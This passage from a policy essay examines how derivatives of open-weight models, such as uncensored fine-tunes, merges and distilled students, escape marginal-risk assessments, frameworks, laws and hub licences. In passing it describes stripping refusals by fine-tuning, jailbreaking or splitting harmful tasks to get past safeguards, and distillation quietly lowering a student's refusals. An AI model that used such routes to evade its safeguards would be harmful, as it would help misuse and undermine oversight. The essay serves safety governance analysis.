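R1 and Llama have different origins, so this route is unlikely to have affected DeepSeek's Llama students. It is more of a concern when the teacher and student come from the same model family. Many open models descend from a few Qwen and Llama bases, and someone might well use an uncensored Qwen fine-tune to write mathematics solutions for another Qwen model. The student might then refuse less often, even though a search for harmful words in the solutions would find nothing, so the only reliable check is to test the student directly. This possible drop in refusals is inferred from the owl and malice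 experiments, and mixing in data from other sources would probably weaken the effect.

### Why the ancestry is hard to trace

DeepSeek included both parent models, R1 and Llama, in the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. A less transparent developer could have uploaded the same weights as an ordinary Llama fine-tune, and nothing in the hub's records would have looked unusual. Comparing weights would confirm the model's link to Llama but wouldn't reveal its link to R1, because it contains none of R1's weights and has a different architecture.

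Casper and colleagues note that methods for identifying a model's family have mostly neglected distillation, though one newer method that needs only a model's outputs might help. Developers don't seem to be preparing for the problem. Casper and colleagues examined technical reports for the ten most downloaded families of language models from 2025, and none mentioned any technique for tracing a model's origins.

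A student model's writing can hint at which model it learned from, for example if it gives the teacher's name as its own or repeats phrases the teacher often uses. But the web is now full of text from popular models. DeepSeek's base model learned from OpenAI's answers on ordinary web pages, though DeepSeek says it did not intend to distil them. A resemblance to another model is therefore weak evidence of how a developer trained its own.

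The best evidence of distillation comes from the company serving the teacher model. Anthropic based its accusations on account records, payment methods and the timing of requests. No such records exist when people run an open teacher on their own machines. Distillation from open models therefore goes mostly unrecorded unless the student's developer reports it, even though this is the kind an assessor of an open release would most need to count.

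## What happens when derivatives become part of later baselines?

Once a derivative is on a model hub, people already have access to it, so the next developer to assess an open release can include it in the baseline. This makes the new release look less risky. It probably happened in OpenAI's 2025 assessment of gpt-oss, because one product in the baseline appears to have been a derivative of a competitor's model.

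### The models in OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI estimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become after malicious fine-tuning, and also asked how much the release would add to what people could already use. Wallace and colleagues gave the second question more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open model after releasing it.

In biology, they compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also included Perplexity Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. They believed it ran on R1, perhaps after further training, and used it to estimate what R1 could do with a browser. To represent closed models, they used a version of OpenAI's o3 that does not refuse requests, as a proxy for what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting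 a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. In cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with o3.

The baseline rose while OpenAI was still assessing gpt-oss. According to the model card, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out. By then, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had finished an outside evaluation and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528. OpenAI ran follow-up tests and found that the two newer models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

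### How the choice of rival changes the margin

The table shows the fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead over each rival on OpenAI's four biology tests, in percentage points. The leads are calculated from the scores that Wallace and colleagues reported. A negative number means the rival scored higher. The tacit knowledge test covers practical know-how that is hard to find outside the field.

| Rival | Tacit knowledge | Creating a biological threat | Errors in published lab protocols | Errors in unpublished lab protocols |
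|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 alone | 7.0 | −2.9 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| Best of R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 | 1.1 | −5.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| The same three, if browsing and biology training had helped them as much as gpt-oss | −7.6 | −14.3 | −1.3 | 5.3 |
| o3 without refusals | −1.2 | −0.5 | −11.0 | −6.5 |

If OpenAI had finished before Kimi K2 came out, it could have reported a 7-point lead on tacit knowledge. With Kimi K2 in the baseline, the lead was about 1 point, although gpt-oss had not changed.

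In the first two rows, the rivals are the models as their developers released them, tested with jailbreak prompts where they refused. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune them or give them a browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimated the rivals' worst case, but they didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every model in the comparison.

The third row is a rough guess at what they would have found. It raises each rival's score by the points that gpt-oss gained from browsing and biology training after its refusals were removed, such as 8.7 on tacit knowledge. The rivals' real gains could have been larger or smaller. On this assumption, gpt-oss leads only on unpublished protocols, the test on which Wallace and colleagues also found a statistically significant lead over the rivals as released.

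The Perplexity tool has a similar effect in SecureBio's four tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 8 points higher than R1-0528 without browsing, but only 1 point higher than the Perplexity tool. On World-Class Biology, it led R1-0528 by 21 points and the Perplexity tool by 5. If Wallace and colleagues were right about what the tool ran on, another company's work on DeepSeek's model had removed most of the measured margin. They put the lead over R1 with browsing at about 3 to 5 points. The average lead over the Perplexity tool rises to 3 points if the best modified version of gpt-oss is used for each test, since the version with the most biology training did not always score highest.

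These choices don't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little biological risk, because stronger versions of the rivals would have made the margin even smaller. But a developer could easily make the opposite error by comparing its own model as released with the best modified versions of rivals' models. On tacit knowledge, gpt-oss as released scored 6.6 points below Kimi K2, and its refusals put it much further behind on the questions about creating a biological threat.

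The fairest comparison depends on who would misuse the model. An attacker with the money and skill to fine-tune gpt-oss could fine-tune Kimi K2 instead, so an assessor should fine-tune both. An attacker who relies on other people's uploads will use an uncensored version, so the assessor should compare the best one likely to be made from the new release with the best one already available. This second comparison is difficult in practice because the rivals' derivatives are already on the hub, while the new model's don't exist yet. An assessor who tests only what exists will include derivatives in the baseline but not in the assessment of the new release.

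### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the most dangerous capability that anyone can get from openly available models scores 40.

1. A developer publishes model A, which raises the score to 50.
2. Over the next year, other people fine-tune A and train other models on its answers. The best of these derivatives raises the score to 56.
3. Another developer publishes model C, which raises the score to 58.

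A's developer tests the model before release and reports a margin of 10 points. C's developer compares C with the best model available, a derivative of A, and reports a margin of 2. The two margins add up to 12, but the score has risen by 18 because A's derivatives added 6 points that neither assessment includes.

A gain of that size is plausible. Browsing and biology training raised the uncensored gpt-oss's score by 5.7 points on published protocols and by 9.0 points on the questions about creating a biological threat.

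The same thing happens with any number of releases. Let xᵢ be the score just before release i, and yᵢ the score just after it. The assessed margin of that release is yᵢ − xᵢ, and the growth between it and the next release is xᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ. The total rise, from x₁ to yₙ, consists of all the margins and all the growth in between, so

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ) = (yₙ − x₁) − Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)

The assessed margins therefore add up to the total rise minus the growth between releases. In the example, 10 + 2 = 18 − 6. If ten releases each add 2 points and the score grows by 3 points in each of the nine intervals between them, the score rises by 47 points, but the assessed margins add up to only 20.

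Besides derivatives, models that developers publish without any assessment also raise the score, as does better software for running models as agents. If the score measured risk instead of capability, it could also fall between releases, for instance if software companies fixed the flaws that attackers were using. The margins would then add up to more than the score's net rise.

A note in METR's review of the gpt-oss tests describes this kind of gap in a real assessment. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The gpt-oss assessment would not cover such a model, but the next developer could include it in the baseline.

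### An effect of one release and a baseline for the next

C's baseline should include A's derivatives, because it should describe the world without C, and A's derivatives would still be in that world. If a regulator stopped C, the score would be 56. The error in the example was that nobody had counted those 6 points as an effect of A.

There are four ways to do the accounts:

| A's assessor expects the derivatives? | C's baseline includes them? | Margin of A | Margin of C | Sum |
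|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| No | No | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Yes | No | 16 | 8 | 24 |

Only the second row gives correct figures for both releases. The derivatives appear in both assessments but are counted only once. They add 6 to A's margin because they exist only if A is released, and they cancel out of C's because they exist whether or not C is released.

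The total in the third row is correct, but a regulator relying on that row would expect stopping C to prevent a rise of 8, when it would prevent a rise of only 2. In the fourth row, the 6 points count twice, once as an effect of A and once as an effect of C.

The correct figure for A is harder to obtain than the table suggests, because A's assessor would have to predict the derivatives a year in advance. The figure of 16 also assumes that the score would have stayed at 40 if A had never come out. If other open models would have raised it to 45 by then anyway, A and its derivatives account for 11 points.

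### Risk creep

Total risk can also grow unnoticed when there are no derivatives. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, uses the term "risk creep" for small increases in risk that add up even though none is large enough to cross a developer's threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns about this build-up. Wallace and colleagues advise developers who use their method to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level without any one release making a clear difference.

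Risk creep and uncounted derivatives call for different remedies. Adding up the published margins would show how far risk had risen through small steps, but the total would omit the growth from derivatives between releases.

Measurement error makes small increases harder to detect. Some of the gpt-oss tests had confidence intervals several percentage points wide. If five releases in a row each raised a score by 2 points, each assessor could honestly report no clear difference from existing models, even though the score had risen by 10 points in total.

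*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how this could affect companies' behaviour. Six developers' safety policies at the time referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors' models. Some of these policies would let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. The brief warns of a sudden race to the bottom after one company defects, and of a slower "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk accumulate unnoticed.

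Williams and colleagues also argue that one more risky model would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if malicious users knew about the existing risky model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Derivatives make the first two more plausible for open models. An uncensored, quantized copy of a rival model may be easy to find and install. But people can also merge models or train one on another's outputs, so a second open model may add more risk than its own score suggests. Accidents are different because the number of people who get bad medical advice from a chatbot depends on how many use one. A new release that brings in new users can increase that harm even if equally unreliable models are already available.

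Williams and colleagues also worry that companies know too little about their competitors' models to compare them properly. This is less of a problem for open models because anyone can download and test them, although even OpenAI could not test all of them thoroughly.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model appear to add little risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

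Suppose the score in the worked example would be 10 without modern AI, and experts consider any score more than 45 points above that unacceptable.

| Event | Rise above the pre-AI level | Margin over the models available just before |
|---|---|---|
| Release of A | 40 | 10 |
| A's derivatives appear | 46 | Nobody assesses it |
| Release of C | 48 | 2 |

The derivatives take the score past the limit when no developer is assessing a release. C's developer would discover this with a pre-AI baseline but miss it with a post-AI one, because a margin of 2 looks harmless. Even with the pre-AI baseline, the discovery would come late, when withholding C would only lower the score from 48 to 46, still above the limit.

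OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge shows how much the two views can differ. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 1 point higher than Kimi K2, a negligible margin. But the model card reports that every model tested beat 63%, the score of a biologist at the 80th percentile of the expert group. The answers that experts most often chose were right 80% of the time, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best models came within five points of that. Multiple-choice scores are only a rough guide to danger, and the models did much worse than experts on laboratory protocols. Still, a reader who saw only the margin would not know that open models were so close to expert scores on this test.

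Older industries often set limits on absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. European transport regulation instead uses a relative test, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But unlike a new train, which usually replaces an old one, a new open model adds to the earlier models, which people can go on using and modifying.

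AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the nuclear limit, or even a shared baseline. They variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues think this may create a false sense of safety, and they list how to measure accumulated risk as an unsolved problem.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum argues that it could disadvantage a careful developer when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide standards. Some of the change since the baseline may also be unrelated to AI, for example if laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023. An assessor can partly account for this by comparing people who use a model with people who have today's other tools but no AI.

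### Krueger's case against marginal risk

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk altogether as a justification for dangerous development. Krueger compares AI developers to virus laboratories. If a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, it can't excuse itself by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless. Krueger argues that developers should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and that looking only at their own contribution to the risk makes such an agreement harder to reach.

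Krueger also makes two practical objections. A developer whose next step would add too much risk can take several smaller steps and arrive at the same place just as quickly. A limit on each company's contribution also does not limit the total. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by ten points.

The objection about small steps is especially strong for derivatives. A developer who divides a release into five parts still has to assess each one. People who fine-tune a model, merge the result and compress the merge usually assess nothing, so they can take many small steps without anyone measuring even the marginal risk of each.

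The comparison with virus laboratories works less well for the misuse of open models. Each laboratory can cause its own accident, so closing one of two equally careless ones roughly halves the risk. Uncensored chatbots are largely substitutes for one another, so removing one of two would change little. Krueger accepts a similar point about developers, whose risks overlap when any one of them would be enough to cause the disaster. The comparison works better for image adapters, because each new one can add a victim.

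Some courts, however, hold people responsible even when risks overlap. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

### What each baseline can tell a developer

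The main reply to Krueger is that a developer has to decide about one model at a time. Withholding C would lower the score by 2. The fixed baseline gives a figure of 48, nearly all of which would remain even if C were withheld. A company that used only this figure might withhold a useful model and make hardly anyone safer. It also could not distinguish C from a model that raised the score by 20, since both would be over the limit.

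This reply supports using marginal risk to guide a single decision. It does not show that 48 is acceptable, or address Krueger's point that developers could achieve more by acting together. For a government deciding whether to fund defences or restrict a whole class of releases, the total matters more than C's contribution.

A developer can report both figures if it labels them clearly. This would follow Alaga and Chen's recommendation that developers state which baseline they use, and Wallace and colleagues' advice to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Anthropic's policy in mid-2025 already combined the two to some extent, with a fixed 2023 baseline for the initial assessment and a later look at competitors. Alaga and Chen also want developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable, which requires tracking it.

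Reporting both would also reveal the missing growth. In the example, A's developer would report 40 points above the pre-AI level and C's developer would report 48, a rise of 8. Since C's margin is 2, the other 6 points must have appeared between the two releases. This wouldn't require anyone to predict A's derivatives, but nobody could tell from the figures alone whether the growth came from them or from another model.

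The subtraction works only if both developers use the same fixed baseline and the same tests, and at present they don't. It also can't be done until the next assessment comes out. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capability calls for a different release threshold. If developers included the best available derivatives in that review, they could discover, before anyone proposed to release C, that the score had passed the limit.

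## What do safety frameworks, laws and model hubs count today?

Developers, legislators and model hubs have written rules that could apply to derivatives. These rules differ in which derivatives count, who must assess them, and how long the duty to assess them lasts after release.

### Company frameworks

A safety framework is a company's public commitment to test its most capable models for severe risks, and to add safeguards or hold a model back if the results cross a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a legal compliance document published in May, still called it the foundation of the company's approach. The current versions of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) date from April 2026. All three companies assess their own models under their safety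 frameworks.

| Company | Changes that outsiders might make | The company's own derivatives | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fine-tunes the model in testing if it will release the weights | New assessment if a distilled or updated model gains unexpectedly much capability | Reassesses as needed when methods improve |
| Meta | Trains the model in dangerous fields to estimate an upper bound | Minor modifications inherit the original's risk rating | Updates its report if events materially alter the assessment |
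| Google | Considers whether people could circumvent or deactivate its safeguards | New assessment if a later version is materially more capable | May update its assessment after incidents |

None of the three frameworks requires tests of the derivatives that other people later publish. The companies instead try to anticipate them by testing before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In its framework, OpenAI acknowledges the weakness of this approach by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do, but the framework sets no date for retesting.

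Meta describes its method in the most detail. For an open release, it assumes that adversaries can train the model further. To assess cybersecurity risk, it fine-tunes the model and gives it simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves less than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats the model as high-risk until harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network, show that it isn't.

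Meta's new framework allows it to release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Its 2025 framework ruled out releasing such a model. For open weights, the new rule may have much the same effect, because the safeguards would have to survive retraining, and current ones generally don't. One of Meta's sample criteria is that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of a set of biological weapons questions. Meeting it is weak evidence that an open model is safe, since anyone can remove the refusals.

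The companies mostly assume that small changes don't matter when they make derivatives of their own models. A footnote in OpenAI's framework exempts the company's distilled, fine-tuned and quantized versions of any model below its High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This makes sense for a quantized copy if only capability matters, but the exemption doesn't account for how many more people can use a copy that runs on a laptop instead of a server, even though its maximum capability is the same. Meta's framework, by contrast, allows assessors to consider cost and access to computing power.

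Google's framework normally recommends strict security for the weights of a dangerous model, because a leak could let people strip the safeguards. Google can waive that recommendation for an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It must still find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, but the factors the framework lists for that decision don't include merges, distillation or other people's fine-tunes.

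The OpenAI, Google and Meta frameworks all define danger relative to something close to a pre-AI baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google's thresholds use a world without generative AI as the baseline, and Meta considers only catastrophes that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Google take existing models into account later, when they decide how much protection is enough. Google treats similarly capable public models with few safeguards as a sign that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if relaxing them doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

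Under these clauses, derivatives can become part of the baseline even if nobody has counted them as an effect of the original release. An uncensored version of a rival's model is a public model with few safeguards, so it could count in favour of Google's next release. Google's wording refers to "non-Google" models, so it is unclear whether a third party's fine-tune of Gemma, Google's own open model, would qualify. If it counts as non-Google, one Google release could make the next look safer.

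Meta has moved the other way. Under its 2025 framework, it mainly assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a test that a model passes easily if similar ones exist. Under the 2026 version, it assesses whether the model would substantially contribute to one. Meta still tests comparable models from other developers, but publishes those results for context.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI zones

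The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is the most explicit about derivatives. In it, Tse and colleagues ask developers to assess a range of possible variants before release. The changes they list include fine-tuning, quantization, merging, distillation, pruning (deleting parts of a model) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

The results place a model in one of three zones. A green-zone model can have a full open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for versions that people may make from it, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. A yellow-zone model needs further safeguards and a restricted or staged release. A model that crosses a red line, such as the one for biological weapons, stays unreleased until the developer has evaluated it again.

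Under this rule, a developer can't justify a full release by pointing to how often the model refuses, because it must assume that the refusals will disappear. But the framework doesn't define "broadly acceptable" with a number. It recommends a holistic judgement, which includes how well society could absorb the harm, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for an open model that surpasses the best closed models, and a simplified one for a model well below them. Under this approach, a given level of capability will call for less testing as closed models improve, even though it is as dangerous as before. An assessor who wants to know whether derivatives have pushed open models past a fixed limit would need the fuller tests.

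Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then gave wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have stopped at each stage, but it could learn from the early stages only how people use the model. Outsiders could not make derivatives until the weights were published, and nobody can reverse that step.

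Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring a released model's derivatives on public hubs and sharing warnings about them. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the response has to come from hubs, hosting companies and others. The framework also lists changes by the developer that should lead it to test again, such as new training data, new tools or a different kind of release. The list does not include a fine-tune by someone else that makes the model much more dangerous, though this could come up in the framework's recommended periodic review of capability trends.

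The framework is voluntary and too new for anyone to judge how developers apply it. Z.AI helped write it, so GLM-5.3 shows what one of the co-authors was already willing to do.

### American laws

The most ambitious attempt to put derivatives into law, California's SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but did not become law. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill defined a "covered model derivative" as a copy of such a model, whether unmodified, modified after training, or combined with other software.

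Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that involved. Any smaller fine-tune would have counted as a derivative and remained the original developer's responsibility. Before release, that developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to prevent its derivatives from doing so. The developer would also have had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year, with no end date.

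SB 1047's baseline excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, but other covered models and their derivatives did not count as "elsewhere". A developer could therefore not have defended a release by pointing to an uncensored version of an earlier large model. This would have prevented derivatives of the largest models from weakening the standard for later releases.

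Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill's definition would have covered small fine-tunes of a large model, but probably not a small student model trained on the large model's outputs, because the student is not a copy.

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, which has no category for derivatives. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning by the developer, and requires a report when a developer releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, a limit that excludes nearly everyone who uploads derivatives to a hub.

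New York's RAISE Act is one of the few laws that mentioned distillation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and the computing for the student cost more than $5 million. The computing to train DeepSeek's largest R1 student cost an estimated $5,000 to $8,000, so even a much larger project would have stayed below the $5 million limit.

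Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53, whose definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. The June text is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the law covers student models. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

Open models may face even less scrutiny at the federal level. The Tech Policy Press commentary *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticises the government for leaving open-weight models out of its review of AI risks. It attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. If officials don't review the original model before release, they are even less likely to review its derivatives.

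### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk (the Act's term for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for others.

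DeepSeek's largest R1 student started from Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, the original training took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The limit is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's training took at most 5.4 × 10²¹, almost 400 times less, yet it raised the model's score on hard science questions by nearly 15 points. Crossing the limit would take about 1.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $3 million at $2 an hour. Removing refusals, merging and quantizing all cost far less.

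The rule is easy to apply and keeps hospitals and hobbyists from accidentally becoming regulated model developers. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a derivative changes the risk, since an uncensored version can take little computing power to make and may still change the risk a great deal. Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification and does not have to document the whole model.

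The guidelines treat a provider's own later versions as part of the same model, so the provider remains responsible for them. Someone else's modification is not part of that model, and if it falls below the one-third limit, nobody has to assess it as a general-purpose model. The original provider is responsible for such a modification only to the extent that it could foresee it.

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, carry out adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they publish them under an open licence. Open models below that level are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to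 downstream users because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release.

The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026. The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

### Duties for people who modify models

Legislators could instead place duties on the people who make derivatives. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine this option in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, written for GovAI, with a focus on the EU and the United Kingdom. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, from an individual to a large corporation.

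They give two reasons why rules for original developers leave gaps. First, a downstream developer can undo the safeguards that the law required. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and somebody reverses that training, the company may have obeyed the law, and the regulator has no power over the person who changed the model. Second, an original developer can't predict every modification, including legitimate improvements that turn out to be useful to criminals. Stricter rules for original developers could also backfire by pushing them to forbid harmless changes.

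Direct duties might require downstream developers to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities, add safeguards and report incidents. Williams and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but they say small developers would bear a disproportionate burden. Many would also lack the information about the original model that a proper test requires. The regulator would have to deal with a vast number of people in many countries. Hugging Face alone listed about 653,000 derivatives with a known parent in February 2026. Spending one hour on each would occupy about 400 full-time officials for a year, and most of those models are harmless or unused.

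A regulator would therefore have to single out the downstream developers most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. The EU's computing limit does this with little effort but misses the uncensored versions. A rule based on purpose would catch more of them. For example, a British bill introduced in 2025 makes it an offence to deal in AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, however little computing they took to make. Such a rule works best where almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make the model. A rule for fine-tunes that find software flaws would be much harder to write, since defenders want the same skill.

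Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers. When governments regulate original developers, they should include some duties to reduce the risk from modifications. Direct duties for downstream developers would come later, in targeted cases where those developers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order is sensible for companies that sell modified models, because regulators can identify and locate them. It is less useful against anonymous uploaders of uncensored models, most of whom had made only one in 10a Labs' census. For open models, a duty on the original developer to test the worst case is probably easier to enforce than duties on downstream developers.

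### What a hub removes

Model hubs are well placed to count derivatives because they can see most of the public ones. Tse and colleagues argue that once a developer has released the weights, hubs and hosting companies are the main parties that can still check who their users are or limit access. But hubs mostly regulate content and conduct, and don't assess how much risk a model adds.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids fraudulent material and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, among other things, but it does not require uploaders to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Hugging Face also does not appear to delete models solely because they don't refuse harmful requests, since thousands of models there are openly tagged as uncensored.

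Hugging Face's enforcement seems to depend heavily on how uploaders present a model. Stokel-Walker reported that it removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but an uploader who describes the same weights as a research tool may attract no attention. Hugging Face has good reasons to tolerate uncensored models, because safety researchers need them and ordinary models sometimes refuse harmless requests. But tolerating them means that a model's presence on the hub is not evidence that anyone has judged it safe.

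### How licence terms disappear

Some developers try to control derivatives through the licence. Meta's Llama licence, for example, forbids certain harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to keep the restrictions. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2.14 million public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 to find out whether such terms survive in derivatives. It identified 1,916 original models with restrictions on harmful use and traced 133,812 descendants.

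The share of descendants that still showed any such restriction halved every 1.31 steps from the original. On the fitted curve, about 59% still show one after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. All the main model families showed large losses.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell from public information which terms apply to a descendant. This was impossible when the descendant had no recognisable licence of its own, and often impossible when its ancestors lacked a licence. After seven steps, an outsider could tell for only 9% of descendants. The researchers call this depth, where the share falls below 20%, the "governance horizon".

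The figure for the first step matters more in practice, because most derivatives are close to their base model. Only 38% of the direct descendants of restricted models had enough information, so an outsider already has trouble with most of them. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps before it collapsed.

The parents of a merge can have conflicting licence terms. When one parent was restricted and another was not, 6.6% of merges had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The difference is small, and the age of the models might explain part of it.

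Licence terms do not collapse in the same way in open software. Xu and colleagues traced restrictive licences through chains of dependent Python packages and found that the terms loosened over the first two steps, then roughly stabilised. A software package includes a machine-readable list of the packages it depends on, so anyone can look up their licences. A fine-tune contains its parent's weights but no record of the parent's terms unless the uploader adds one.

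The researchers then simulated two remedies. In the first, the hub automatically gave a model without a licence the terms of its ancestors. This had no effect on the horizon when the hub applied it to fewer than half of the affected models, because many had no ancestor with a known licence. In the second, the hub also required a definite licence where there was nothing to inherit, with restrictive terms as the default. This moved the horizon from 7 steps to an average of 8.5 when the hub applied it to half of the affected models, and to nearly 20 when the hub applied it to three quarters.

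The study measures visible restrictions, but a restriction may be legally binding even if it isn't visible. Even a visible restriction would not stop a fraudster, who has already decided to break the law. Licence terms can influence companies and universities that want to comply, but an assessor shouldn't count them as protection against deliberate misuse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its proposals for better documentation and licences would need to be backed by technical detection of misuse and robust enforcement.

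Xu and colleagues also suggest that hubs keep their own register of which model came from which, so the record no longer depends on uploaders. Such a register would help an assessor count fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies, though it would miss most distillation.

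## Should a release be charged with what other people make from it?

Current rules give no common answer to whether a developer should count the models that other people make from its release. There is a short argument that it should:

1. An assessment made to decide on a release should estimate the difference the release makes to the world.
2. Derivatives are a predictable result of releasing an open model.
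3. Some harmful derivatives would not exist without the release, or would be less capable, or would appear later.
4. The expected harm from those derivatives therefore belongs in the estimate, to the extent that the release adds to it.

Charging a release with a harm here means including that harm in the estimate of the release's effects. It doesn't imply that the developer is to blame.

### How well the premises hold

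The first premise suits a decision about whether to publish, but some assessments have other purposes. A school choosing a chatbot needs to know how the version it installs will behave, and an uncensored copy elsewhere does not affect that.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. The paper treats safety as a property of a whole system at least as much as of a model, and argues that nobody can assure the safety of AI without considering its intended use. This view may cast doubt on any single risk estimate for a model's weights, because a hospital's note-taking tool and a fraudster's chatbot can run on the same ones. The developer still needs an estimate, though, because it has to decide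 whether to release the weights before either product exists. Derivatives are also a step closer to actual uses than the original model is, so this view of safety is, if anything, a reason to include them in the assessment.

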